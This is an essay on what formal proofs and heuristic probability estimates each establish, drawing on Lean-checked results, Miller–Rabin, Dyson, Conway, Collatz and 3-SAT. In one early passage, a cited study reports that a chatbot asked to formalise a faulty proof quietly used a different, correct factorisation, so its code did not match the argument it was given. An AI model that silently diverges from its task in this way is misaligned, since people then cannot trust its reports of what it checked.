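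The reader of a formal theorem needs to understand only the final statement and the definitions it uses, because a badly chosen definition in the middle of a valid proof can't make the conclusion false. For the Riemann hypothesis, the definitions used in the statement were already in Mathlib. Other theorems require far more reading. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. Xena counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions behind the statement. Many of them describe exceptional groups, and Xena had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

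The formal theorem may also not be the one people are talking about, so it is worth checking. In October 2026, OpenAI published roughly 290 results with Lean code. Xena found about 38 in which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

A formal proof doesn't show that a written argument accompanying it is correct, either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked to put this argument into Lean, the chatbot produced a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead of the one in the written proof.

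Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and the code for OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the code uses five. They claim only that mathematicians have to check the paper separately, not that it is wrong.

### Axioms and models

Euclid proved that the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees. On a globe, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator can have three right angles. Euclid's proof contains no mistake, but it relies on an axiom about parallel lines that doesn't hold on a globe. Checking the proof could not show a navigator that it was the wrong axiom to use.

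A proof also cannot show that the axioms of mathematics are free of contradiction without assuming something further. Hales describes a result that lets mathematicians translate between set theory and a version of Lean's logic, if set theory includes extra axioms about very large infinite sets. This is reassuring for people who already trust set theory. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. One defeasible reason to trust the usual axioms is that people have used them for a century without finding a contradiction.

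There is also a gap between a mathematical model, such as the Navier–Stokes equations, and the thing it describes. OpenAI's computer-checked proof shows that the speed of a fluid that obeys these equations can become infinite in a finite time, even if the outside force acting on it is smooth. Water won't do this, because it consists of molecules. The equations treat it as continuous, so they must stop describing it accurately before the speed becomes infinite. Physicists need measurements to find out where the equations apply, since the proof only establishes what follows from them.

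### Is a tiny chance of error as good as a proof?

Probabilities can also come with a proved limit on error. The best-known example is the Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a large odd number n is prime. It uses two facts about primes. First, if n is prime and a is a whole number from 1 to n − 1, then aⁿ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. Second, if n is prime and the square of a number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n, then the number itself leaves a remainder of 1 or n − 1.

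Each round of the test goes as follows:

1. Pick a at random from 1 to n − 1.
2. Find the remainder of aⁿ⁻¹ on division by n.
3. While the remainder is 1 and the exponent is even, halve the exponent and find the new remainder.
4. If the last remainder is neither 1 nor n − 1, then n is not prime, and a is a "witness" to this. Otherwise, n passes the round.

The number 91 is not prime (it is 7 × 13), but it passes the test for 18 of the 90 possible choices of a. With a = 10, it passes because dividing 10⁹⁰ by 91 leaves a remainder of 1 and dividing 10⁴⁵ by 91 leaves 90, as could happen if 91 were prime. With a = 3, the remainder of 3⁹⁰ is also 1, but 3⁴⁵ leaves 27 rather than 1 or 90, which shows that 91 is not prime.

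For any odd number that isn't prime, at most a quarter of the possible choices in each round let it pass the test. The chance that it passes k rounds is therefore at most 4⁻ᵏ, which is about 8 × 10⁻³¹ after 50 rounds. As *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics* (2020) explains, a verdict that a number is not prime is always correct, so only a verdict of "prime" can be wrong.

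To bound the chance that a number that has passed is composite, we also need to know how common primes are among the numbers tested. About one in 345 odd numbers of 300 digits is prime, so if a randomly chosen odd number of that length passes 50 rounds, the chance that it is composite is at most about 3 × 10⁻²⁸.

Mathematicians nevertheless don't accept a passed test as establishing that a number is prime. The philosopher Don Fallis argued in 1997 that they have no good epistemic reason for this, meaning no good reason to do with knowledge or truth. In *What Do Mathematicians Want?* (2002), he asked what goals could explain the choice. Mathematicians do accept proofs that are long and complicated, skip steps, or rely partly on computers, and any of these can easily have a greater chance of error than 50 rounds of the test. The Collatz episode supports this point, since nobody could have put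 the chance of a bug in Lean's kernel anywhere near as low as 10⁻³⁰.

Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, answers that probabilistic arguments lack a property of proofs called transferability. A proof is transferable if other experts can convince themselves of the theorem by working through it, without taking the author's word for anything. Suppose Alice tells Bob that 91 passed five rounds, with a = 9, 10, 12, 16 and 17. Bob can confirm every calculation, but he can't confirm that Alice picked these numbers at random. She could have chosen them because they let 91 pass. The bound of 4⁻⁵ applies only to random choices, so Bob has to trust Alice.

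Bob could draw five numbers himself and would probably find a witness. But then his evidence would be his own experiment, not the argument Alice sent him. Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, rejects parts of Easwaran's definition and argues that random tests are transferable under any suitable definition. Fallis (2011) also replies to Easwaran, in *Probabilistic proofs and the collective epistemic goals of mathematicians*, agreeing that mathematicians' goals as a community matter but denying that transferability explains why they completely reject probabilistic proofs.

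Easwaran seems right that there is a difference, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis helps show it. Rubinstein didn't have to trust Alpöge or Claude, because the files contained everything needed to repeat the check. But Rubinstein did have to trust software and computers. Nobody can work through 17 million lines the way an expert works through a short proof, so this kind of transferability is weaker than the traditional kind.

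The same proof makes a version of the primality test transferable. In 1976 Gary Miller showed that, if a generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, every odd composite number has a fairly small witness. Eric Bach later proved, under the same hypothesis, that there is always one below 2(ln n)². Now that Alpöge has proved the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, the form both results need, trying every a up to that limit proves whether n is prime. A 300-digit number requires fewer than a million trials. Other methods could already prove that a number is prime, but this one is just the original test without the random choices, so Bob can repeat it exactly.

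*Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge* (2022) gives another reason for rejecting probabilistic proofs, based on a puzzle about lotteries. Each ticket in a large lottery is almost certain to lose. If that were enough for knowledge, a person could know of every ticket that it will lose, even though one of them will win. Long lists of test results raise a similar difficulty. A composite number passes ten rounds with probability at most about one in a million, but if ten million composite numbers go through ten rounds each, the bound allows for about ten mistakes. A list can therefore very probably contain an error even though each number on it is very probably prime. A list of proved primes doesn't have this problem, however long it is.

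### Labelling conjectures

The Miller–Rabin test also differs from most heuristic arguments in having a proved error bound. Nobody has proved how often estimates like the one for twin primes go wrong. Fallis's argument therefore gives such estimates little support, even if it succeeds for randomized tests.

Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn discussed the role of such arguments in their 1993 article *Theoretical Mathematics*. Physicists and some mathematicians had been making striking mathematical claims without proofs. Jaffe and Quinn welcomed speculation but wanted authors to label it, writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show" when they lacked a full proof. They also wanted much of the credit to go to whoever later proved the result. Otherwise, an announcement could stall a field, because other mathematicians couldn't safely build on the result but would get little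 credit for proving it.

Formal libraries now do some of this labelling. In the *Formal Conjectures* collection, each open problem is tagged as open and has the word "sorry" in place of a proof. Lean tracks which results depend on a "sorry", so repeated citation cannot turn a conjecture into a theorem unnoticed.

One of Jaffe and Quinn's examples was William Thurston, who had announced a major theorem about three-dimensional spaces without publishing a complete proof. Thurston replied in 1994 with *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*. He thought they had started from the wrong question. In his view, mathematicians aim to help people understand mathematics, and proofs are only one way of doing this. Early in his career he had proved many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. He recalled that other people then left the field, partly because his papers were hard to learn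 from. With the theorem about three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching the ideas.

Thurston also denied that mathematics is reliable mainly because of formal checking. He credited people who think critically about ideas and notice when something doesn't fit. This described mathematics fairly in 1994, but it doesn't explain why anyone trusts the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which formal checkers accepted before people understood it.

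Thurston's remarks on the four-colour theorem fit the new proof better. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a long computer calculation to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Thurston thought people were dissatisfied with this proof because they wanted to understand it, not because they doubted the theorem. Rubinstein has been writing a readable account of the Riemann proof with the help of three AI systems. The draft of 22 November 2026 ran to 265 pages and reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims, none of which it proved outright.

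## What does the number in an estimate mean, and which questions can it answer?

The first estimate for Fermat's equation with fourth powers gave a 2.8% chance of a solution. That chance cannot be measured by repeated trials, because a solution either exists or it doesn't. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Timothy Gowers (2023) uses a smaller case to ask what such a percentage could mean. He takes the five digits of 2¹²⁰⁰ starting at the 201st and adds the number they form to 1,000,000. About 7% of the numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime, so before looking up the digits, he put the probability that the result is prime at 7%.

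The digits are 06441, and 1,006,441 is prime. The 7% was still sensible, because it describes a class of recipes that Gowers could have used instead, such as starting at the 130th digit or taking digits from √2. About seven in a hundred of these should give a prime. The estimate applies only if the chosen recipe is typical of the class. For example, using the last five digits of 2¹²⁰⁰ would have made the result even, so the probability of a prime would have been 0.

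An estimate can also be off by chance, even when nothing is wrong with it. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100. The estimate, corrected for small primes, is about 1.6 pairs. If the chances of each pair occurring are independent, the probability of finding none is about 21%, and the probability of finding four or more is about 7%. There are four pairs, starting at 10,007, 10,037, 10,067 and 10,091. That is a little unusual, but no reason to distrust the formula. This predicted spread is the estimate's chance uncertainty.

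The stated probability also doesn't cover the risk that the reasoner missed a consideration. The crude argument about x and x + 1 gave a probability of 1 that both are prime infinitely often, but they are both prime only once. The reasoner calculated this probability by assuming that nothing relates the two numbers, so the probability can't measure how likely that assumption is to be wrong.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

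Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put both kinds of uncertainty into one number. Suppose a scientific report concludes that some catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the report's argument is sound. The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of X if A is true. What the reader wants is

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

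Say the argument looks very solid, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. Say also that the catastrophe would be unlikely even then, again with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The result is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

which is a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the headline figure smaller barely helps. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. With the same allowance for flaws, that figure also gives about 10⁻⁶.

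The chance that the report contains a flaw may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they examined all of them as closely as the top journals do. One safety analysis for an earlier collider, the RHIC, put one risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year with an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one. The RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety case. The case relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but if it hadn't, nobody would be here to notice. After allowing for this, they still found the risk to be tiny.

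For a heuristic argument, A has to mean more than that the argument contains no mistakes. The arithmetic in the argument about x and x + 1 was correct, but the default assumption failed. P(X | not A) is the probability of X that remains when someone has learned that the argument doesn't work and has nothing to replace it. Pollock would call what they learned an undercutting defeater. Ord and colleagues concede that this probability is usually the hardest number to estimate.

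Extra uncertainty tends to raise a probability close to 0, because almost any other value is higher, and to lower one close to 1, because almost any other value is lower. In the middle of the range, it could do either. The Riemann hypothesis is an example of a downward adjustment. If the primes behaved like a suitable random set, the hypothesis would hold with probability 1. In 2023, three years before Alpöge's proof, Gowers gave it at least a 90% chance. The difference makes sense as an allowance for some way in which the primes might not resemble a random set.

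No argument can eliminate the second term, since it would have to establish its own soundness, but independent arguments can shrink it. A 2008 analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, which Mangano co-wrote, first argued that tiny black holes would evaporate. It then argued that if they didn't, they would be unable to shed their electric charge, so the survival of existing stars would be evidence of safety. Finally, it argued that if they could also shed their charge, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have destroyed stars that we can still see. All three arguments would have to fail for a disaster to happen.

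### How easily the number would move

We might assign a probability of 1/2 both to a fair coin landing heads and to an unfamiliar circuit outputting 1, but we have good evidence for the first number and none for the second. The economist John Maynard Keynes called the amount of relevant evidence behind a probability its weight. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes thought that weight was hard to measure and that people could compare the weights of two arguments only in some cases. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) recounts that he returned to the idea in his *General Theory* to explain that by "very uncertain" he did not mean "very improbable".

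In the 1970s the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed a related measure, resilience. Given a list of things one might learn, a probability's resilience is 1 minus the largest change that any of them would make to it. For example, a fair coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads, and so does a coin drawn from a bag in which half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. Seeing the fair coin tossed once doesn't change the probability of heads on its next toss, so the resilience relative to that information is 1. For the coin from the bag, one toss moves the probability from 1/2 to either 0 or 1, so the resilience is 1/2.

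An estimate's weight can increase while its resilience falls. Noticing the identity that turns one solution of a³ + b³ = c³ into another added evidence but made the estimate much less stable. Resilience also depends on the list, and nobody could have listed that identity before someone thought of it, so a resilience figure for an estimate is itself an estimate.

People often express doubt by being vague. Lewis (2023), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues that replacing 0.37 with "roughly 0.4" or "fairly unlikely" only throws information away. Lewis recommends giving the precise figure and adding how far it would probably move after, say, another hour's thought.

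### Sizes and probabilities

Some estimates are precise and very stable and still leave the question open. SHA-256 is a standard procedure that turns data of any length into 256 bits that look random. Christiano and colleagues ask whether there is a 256-bit input for which every output bit is 0. They estimate the probability in three steps:

1. Treat the inputs to each operation inside SHA-256 as independent. Practically every bit it computes, including each output bit, is then equally likely to be 0 or 1.
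2. Treat the output bits as independent of one another. Any given input then gives all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶.
3. Treat different inputs as independent. There are 2²⁵⁶ of them, so the probability that at least one gives all zeros is 1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁵⁶)^(2²⁵⁶) ≈ 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

We should expect one such input on average, but by chance there may be several or, with probability 37%, none. A computer that tried a billion billion inputs per second would need about 4 × 10⁵¹ years to try them all, and sampling would almost certainly miss a single input among so many.

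Some hidden relations would change the answer. For example, if SHA-256 never gave two 256-bit inputs the same output, each possible output would occur exactly once, and the probability would be 1. But Christiano and colleagues consider the estimate extremely resilient. Although anyone can change it by about 2⁻²⁵⁶, the researchers say an argument that changed it by even 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes.

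An estimate can be good for one question about a system and useless for another. Christiano and colleagues imagine fifteen balls on the left half of a frictionless pool table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction, and ask how likely it is that most of them are on the left half 20 seconds later. If we treat the balls as independent, each soon has almost exactly a 50% chance of being on either side, so the answer is very close to 50%.

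We might also ask how far the true probability is from 50% after a long time t. In the estimate, this difference shrinks exponentially. But the balls may all happen to move almost parallel to the dividing line, in separate lanes, so that by time t they have not collided and are all still on the left. The chance of this shrinks only like 1/t¹⁵, so this case eventually accounts for most of the true difference. The estimate leaves it out because it assumes independence.

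### Surprises and where to look next

People can also use an estimate to judge which findings should surprise them. Gowers gives the example of e^(π√163), which is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…. The probability that an arbitrary number would be this close to a whole number is about 1.5 in a trillion. This one is so close because it equals 640,320³ + 744 plus some extremely small terms. Someone who had seen only the first twelve decimal places might have wrongly guessed that it was a whole number, but they would have been right to look for an explanation.

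Gowers calls the general rule the "no-miracle" principle: a surprising mathematical statement won't be true unless there is a reason for it. He limits it to natural statements, because anyone can describe an arbitrary coincidence after seeing it.

Christiano and colleagues found a relation they had missed by investigating why their estimates were surprisingly poor for some networks. They were estimating a total over all the round trips that visit every point of a network once. Such a trip must leave and arrive at each point exactly once, and they treated these two conditions as independent. This worked well for many networks, but when a few connections carried most of the weight, it did worse than their crudest method. The calculation involved drawing connections at random, and drawing the same one twice breaks both conditions together. Correcting for this improved the estimates.

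Mathematicians also need estimates to decide what to try to prove. To show that P implies Q, they often look for an intermediate statement R that follows from P and leads to Q. Several candidates may look possible, and each could take months to investigate, so mathematicians have to judge which are likely to be true before they have a proof. Gowers considers this judgment an essential part of research.

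### Decisions that cannot wait

In 1986 engineers opposed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart soon after take-off. They had no large trials from which to calculate the risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares them with people who warn about AI, and argues that rough probabilities are the only option when a choice can't be avoided. Waiting for a proof is also a choice, because it means postponing the launch.

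Anyone who has to act on an estimate should use P(X), which allows for flaws in the argument, rather than P(X | A), which assumes the argument is sound. Ord and colleagues apply this to the Large Hadron Collider. The destruction of the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths for the experiment, the probability of disaster had to be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety argument had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. The collider has since run for years without a disaster, but this doesn't show who was right, because a disaster was very unlikely on either view.

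For most decisions the correction is too small to matter. It might change a risk from 10% to 10.001%. It matters when an argument gives a tiny probability and the stakes are enormous.

### Probably true, perhaps unprovable

Some statements are very likely true even though they may have no proof. Kurt Gödel showed that unprovable truths exist. In *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?*, the physicist Freeman Dyson (2005) wanted to give an example that anybody could understand. He chose the statement that reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five. For instance, reversing 2¹⁷ = 131,072 gives 270,131, which is not a power of five.

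For any given number of digits, there are on average about 3.3 powers of two and 1.4 powers of five. If their digits are effectively random, the expected number of matches among all numbers with ten or more digits is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Smaller powers are easy to check, and none of them match. Dyson therefore put the chance of a match at less than one in a billion.

He also argued that the statement can't be proved, because a proof would need some non-random property of the digits. Such a property exists if we replace powers of five with powers of three. Reversing a number doesn't change the sum of its digits, and a number is a multiple of 3 exactly when that sum is. No power of two is a multiple of 3, so the reverse of a power of two can't be one either.

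Powers of five from 125 onwards all end in 125 or 625, so a power of two that reverses to one of them must begin with 521 or 526. This quick test rules out 2¹⁹ = 524,288. Lipton (2014), in *More on Testing Dyson's Conjecture*, discusses ways of applying this kind of test to powers of two that are too large to write down. But one of the blog's readers pointed out that every string of digits, if it doesn't start with zero, begins some power of two, so checking a fixed number of leading digits can't rule out every power.

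This fits Dyson's view that there is no proof, but doesn't establish that view. Calude (2018), in *Dyson Statements that Are Likely to Be True but Unprovable*, asks what probability Dyson's "chance" refers to, and whether the statement is unprovable from the usual axioms of set theory. Failing to see a reason is weak evidence that none exists. Another reader of Lipton's blog used Dyson's reasoning to argue that if solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations always stay smooth, nobody can prove that they do. OpenAI's computer-checked proof has since shown that they don't always stay smooth when an outside force acts on the fluid.

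The mathematician John Conway (2013) explains in *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems* why this sort of claim is hard to confirm. If a statement like Dyson's were false, a counterexample would disprove it. A proof that the statement can't be disproved would therefore show that it has no counterexample and is true. So nobody can use the usual axioms to prove that those axioms leave the statement unsettled.

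Conway's own example uses the following rule, in which k is a whole number:

- 2k goes to 3k.
- 4k + 1 goes to 3k + 1.
- 4k − 1 goes to 3k − 1.

Starting at 4, the rule gives 6, 9, 7, 5 and then 4 again. Starting at 8, it gives 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34 and so on, and Conway believed that the sequence never returns to 8. An even number grows by half, and an odd number shrinks by about a quarter. If the two kinds are equally common, the sequence grows by about 6% per step on average. After 200,000 steps it had passed 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. The numbers also grow when the rule is run backwards, so the sequence could return to 8 only if the two ends met by accident. Conway called such facts "probvious", short for probabilistically obvious. In January 2026, *Determinants of modular Collatz graphs and variants* still listed only the four cycles he had known, with "probably no others".

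Conway reported one observation that counts against his estimate. The sequence that contains 82 falls by a factor of more than 75,000 over 227 steps, during which he expected it to grow by a factor of about 500,000. This is like getting 149 heads in 227 tosses of a fair coin, and the chance of at least that many is one or two in a million. But the fall stood out on a graph of more than 200,000 steps, and an unusual run somewhere among so many is much less surprising. Conway also found that the sequences looked more regular over longer stretches.

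Conway told readers who wanted a proof that fallacies in published proofs are far more common than the accident that would bring the sequence back to 8. The comparison isn't quite fair. The probability of the accident is P(X | A), where A is the assumption that odd and even numbers turn up as if at random. The rate of fallacies is P(not A) for a different sort of argument, a proof. Conway's estimate has its own P(not A), the probability that some relation like the identity for cubes governs his rule, and this is much larger than the probability of the accident.

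### Does an estimate show why something is true?

Christiano and colleagues think that a heuristic argument can explain an answer as well as predict it. Like a short proof, it can identify the features of the problem that make the answer what it is. They think explanation has little to do with certainty. Checking every input of a large circuit gives certainty but explains almost nothing, since each case looks like a separate coincidence, so they would count an explanation's length against it. If there are infinitely many twin primes, they expect the reason to be roughly what the estimate suggests, which is that primes are common enough and nothing prevents the pairs.

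One reasonable requirement for an explanation is that we can use it to work out how the answer would change if the problem were different. The twin prime estimate meets this requirement, because we can also use it to predict the number of prime pairs with a gap of 6, which we could not learn by counting twin primes.

Sampling can provide some of the same information if the experimenter varies the problem. In the three-coin circuit, a few dozen runs with z2 fixed at 0 and a few dozen with it fixed at 1 would show that z2 affects the output. They wouldn't show that this happens because z2 feeds both ORs. Christiano and colleagues are therefore right that sampling misses something, but it misses less than a comparison with plain sampling suggests.

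A more serious difficulty is that an estimate can be right for the wrong reason. According to the estimate for fourth powers, a⁴ + b⁴ = c⁴ probably has no solution because the odds are against one. Fermat's proof instead shows that any solution would lead to a smaller one, and positive whole numbers can't keep getting smaller for ever. His argument would rule out solutions even if the odds had favoured them, as they did for cubes. Christiano and colleagues accept that a fact can have more than one sufficient explanation, and that further structure may show that the first explanation was mistaken. They also say they can't formally define the relevant sense of "why".

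An explanation drawn from an estimate is therefore as defeasible as the number. In Dyson's example, there may be no deeper explanation to find. Under Gowers's principle, a truth needs a reason only if it would otherwise be surprising, and it isn't surprising that an accident with a probability below one in a billion never happens.

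## Why is an estimate so much cheaper than a proof?

The twin prime estimate takes a few lines of arithmetic, but more than a century of work has not produced a proof that there are infinitely many twin primes. According to Christiano and colleagues, this is because an estimate only has to account for the relations someone has noticed so far, while a proof also has to rule out every other relation or coincidence that could change the answer.

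Suppose a calculation combines 10,000 quantities. They form about 50 million pairs, each with a covariance that may matter. Someone who has worked out a hundred of these covariances can use them in an estimate and enter 0 for the rest, which takes no extra work. (Some formal systems of default reasoning require a check for objections first, which can take a lot of computation.) In a proof, we may enter 0 only where we have shown that it is correct. Otherwise, we know only that the covariance lies between plus and minus the product of the two standard deviations, which measure how far each quantity typically strays from its average. The proof must then hold for every possible combination of covariances, including the one in which all 10,000 quantities rise and fall together.

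*Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes these unknown interactions as error terms. A proof needs a worst-case bound on each of them, even those that have nothing to do with why the conclusion is true. More generally, ARC says that "it is hard to prove a lack of structure". Proving that there is no pattern requires excluding even patterns that nobody has thought of, whereas we can prove that a pattern exists by pointing to it.

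### The digits of π

If we know of no pattern in the digits of π, the default estimate is that a tenth of them are zeros. We should then expect 100,000 zeros in the first million digits after the decimal point, give or take about 300, and there are 99,959. Mathematicians believe more strongly that π is normal, meaning that every block of k digits appears with frequency 10⁻ᵏ. ARC gives this as an example of a fact whose proof people consider out of reach.

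In the 1760s Johann Lambert proved that π is irrational, so its digits never settle into a repeating block. But the number 0.101001000100001… is also irrational, and it contains only 0s and 1s. Lambert's theorem therefore doesn't rule out that π contains only 0s and 1s from some distant digit onwards. A proof of normality would have to rule out this and every other pattern that makes some block occur too often or too rarely.

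Some other numbers are much easier to prove normal. In 1933, David Champernowne proved that 0.123456789101112…, which lists the whole numbers in order, is normal. Its obvious pattern lets us count how often each block of digits occurs. Nobody knows of a similar pattern in π that would help prove that π is normal.

### The Collatz problem

The Collatz conjecture, the subject of the false disproof that Lean accepted, is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd. The number of steps varies widely. In Scientific American's examples, 42 takes eight steps and 27 takes 111.

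The estimate comes from counting halvings. Tripling an odd number and adding 1 always gives an even number. Half of all even numbers are also divisible by 4, a quarter by 8, and so on, so if the result behaves like a random even number, we can halve it twice on average before reaching an odd number. One tripling and two halvings multiply the number by about 3/4. The sequence should therefore shrink, and since these three steps reduce ln n by about ln(4/3), a large number n should reach 1 after roughly

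3 ÷ ln(4/3) × ln n ≈ 10.43 ln n

steps.

A proof also has to cover the numbers for which halvings are unusually rare, and some of these are easy to construct. Starting from 1,023, which is 2¹⁰ − 1, the sequence alternates between tripling and a single halving for twenty steps and climbs to 59,048, which is 3¹⁰ − 1. Starting from 2ᵏ − 1 with a larger k gives a longer climb. In the estimate, such starting points are too rare to matter, and an ordinary descent should follow each climb. A proof of the conjecture has to show that no sequence climbs often enough to grow without bound, and that none returns to its starting point without passing through 1.

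The Collatz conjecture was still open at the start of December 2026. On 26 November, Evans (2026) introduced it to newspaper readers in *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture* as easy to state and hard to prove. On 1 December, theHigherGeometer suggested that it might be the hardest well-known conjecture that is simple to explain.

A result by Lech Mazur from September 2026 proves part of the estimate. ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work on open problems, presents it with a proof checked in Lean. At least a fixed positive fraction of the numbers n below any large enough limit reach 1 within 10.46 ln n steps. Earlier theorems either showed only that sequences descend or covered a fraction of the numbers that shrinks towards zero as the limit grows. The constant 10.46 is barely above the estimated 10.43. If the estimate is right, almost all large numbers finish within 10.46 ln n steps, but the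 theorem guarantees this only for a fraction that could be very small.

ARC points out that natural generalisations of the Collatz problem are undecidable, which means that no single procedure can answer the question for all of them. Conway showed in 1972 that rules of this type, which use a number's remainder to decide what to multiply it by, can imitate any computer program. A sequence that looks random may therefore be carrying out a calculation. A proof of the Collatz conjecture must use some specific property of its rule, while much the same estimate works for any rule with no known pattern.

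Christiano and colleagues argue that mathematicians choose subjects in which proofs are possible, so their success in proving difficult things doesn't show that proofs are easier to find than these examples suggest. Number theory grew because people have been able to prove interesting things about primes for thousands of years. We could imagine an equally rich branch of mathematics about rules like Collatz's, but it doesn't exist, partly because people have made so little progress with such rules.

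They also describe a complicated function f that gives 0 or 1 for each whole number, with no apparent structure. The claim is that for every N above 100, more than 1% of f's first N values are 1s. If the values behave like tosses of a fair coin, the chance that the claim fails for some N is less than 10⁻²⁸. But proving the claim seems to require finding some special structure in f. The lack of structure makes the estimate reliable and leaves nothing to build a proof from, much as in Dyson's example of reversed powers of two.

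### Life on a billiard table

Christiano and colleagues' pool table illustrates how much more computation a proof can take than an estimate. Each of the table's fifteen balls has two coordinates for position and two for velocity, so it takes 60 numbers to describe the table at any moment. If we divide the range of each number into ten intervals, there are 10⁶⁰ combinations, more than any computer could keep track of.

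The estimate treats the balls as independent, so we need to follow only one ball's four numbers, which have 10⁴ combinations, and can model the other fourteen balls as a source of random collisions. The amount of work doesn't depend on the number of balls, so the same calculation would work for 10²⁰ gas molecules, which nobody could simulate one by one.

To prove that this estimate is accurate, we would have to show that the balls rarely move in a coordinated way. The case in which they all travel in separate lanes is simple enough to analyse. Christiano and colleagues also raise the much stranger case of life, which a physical system can produce given enough matter, energy and time, as the Earth did. Organisms copy themselves and move matter around in highly coordinated ways, so an estimate that treats every particle as unrelated would be completely wrong about a system that contains them.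 A proof would therefore also have to establish that the system rarely produces life.

Fifteen balls are presumably too few to form robust self-copying structures. On a very large table, though, starting with all the balls on one side could provide energy for such structures, because the balls tend to spread out. Christiano and colleagues find it hard to imagine building them out of pool balls, but don't see how to rule them out. They think a proof might be possible for the pool table because the imbalance is the only source of energy and disappears exponentially fast. If the energy lasted longer, they would no longer expect a proof.

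### Random formulas

We can measure the gap more exactly with a puzzle called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as (x₁ OR NOT x₇ OR x₁₂), each joining three variables or negated variables. The question is whether we can set every variable to true or false so that all the clauses are true. Our example has 100 variables and 1,000 randomly chosen clauses.

A random setting makes a clause false only if all three of its parts are false, which has probability 1/8. It therefore satisfies all 1,000 clauses with probability (7/8)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁵⁸. There are 2¹⁰⁰ settings, so the expected number of solutions is

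2¹⁰⁰ × (7/8)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻²⁸.

We should be almost certain that the formula has no solution. If its clauses were drawn fairly at random, we can even prove a bound on the chance that it has one. But like the error bound of the Miller–Rabin test, that bound depends on how the random choices were made, which we can't tell from the formula alone.

A solution to a formula is a short proof that one exists, and anyone can check it against the 1,000 clauses. Proving that no solution exists means excluding all 2¹⁰⁰ settings. A standard method is resolution, which has a single rule. From (x OR A) and (NOT x OR B), we may conclude (A OR B), because x is either true or false. We keep combining clauses until we derive both a variable and its negation, which is a contradiction.

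If the number of clauses per variable is fixed and large enough (ten is more than enough), almost every random formula has no solution. Václav Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that, for almost every such formula, the length of the shortest resolution proof that it has no solution grows exponentially with the number of variables.

With 100 variables, the resolution proof is still short enough for a modern computer to refute the formula quickly. With 1,000 variables and 10,000 clauses, the estimate still takes two multiplications and gives about 10⁻²⁷⁹, but the length of the resolution proof grows exponentially with the number of variables.

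AI has recently made many proofs easier to find, and djbinder describes the leading systems as superhuman at solving open problems. This doesn't help with resolution, because Chvátal and Szemerédi's theorem is about the length of the shortest proof, however it is found. Other methods may allow shorter proofs. Nobody has shown that every method needs exponentially long proofs for some formulas, and doing so would settle the P versus NP problem.

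The estimate can also be badly wrong about a formula that looks random. Suppose someone chooses a secret setting of the variables, then draws random clauses and keeps the first 1,000 in which that setting makes either exactly one part or all three parts true. The formula has a solution, because the secret setting makes every clause true. But under that setting each part is true half the time, and any two parts of a clause are both true a quarter of the time, just as in an ordinary random formula. Counting how often variables or pairs of variables appear with a NOT therefore won't reveal the selection, and anyone unaware of it will estimate 10⁻²⁸ solutions.

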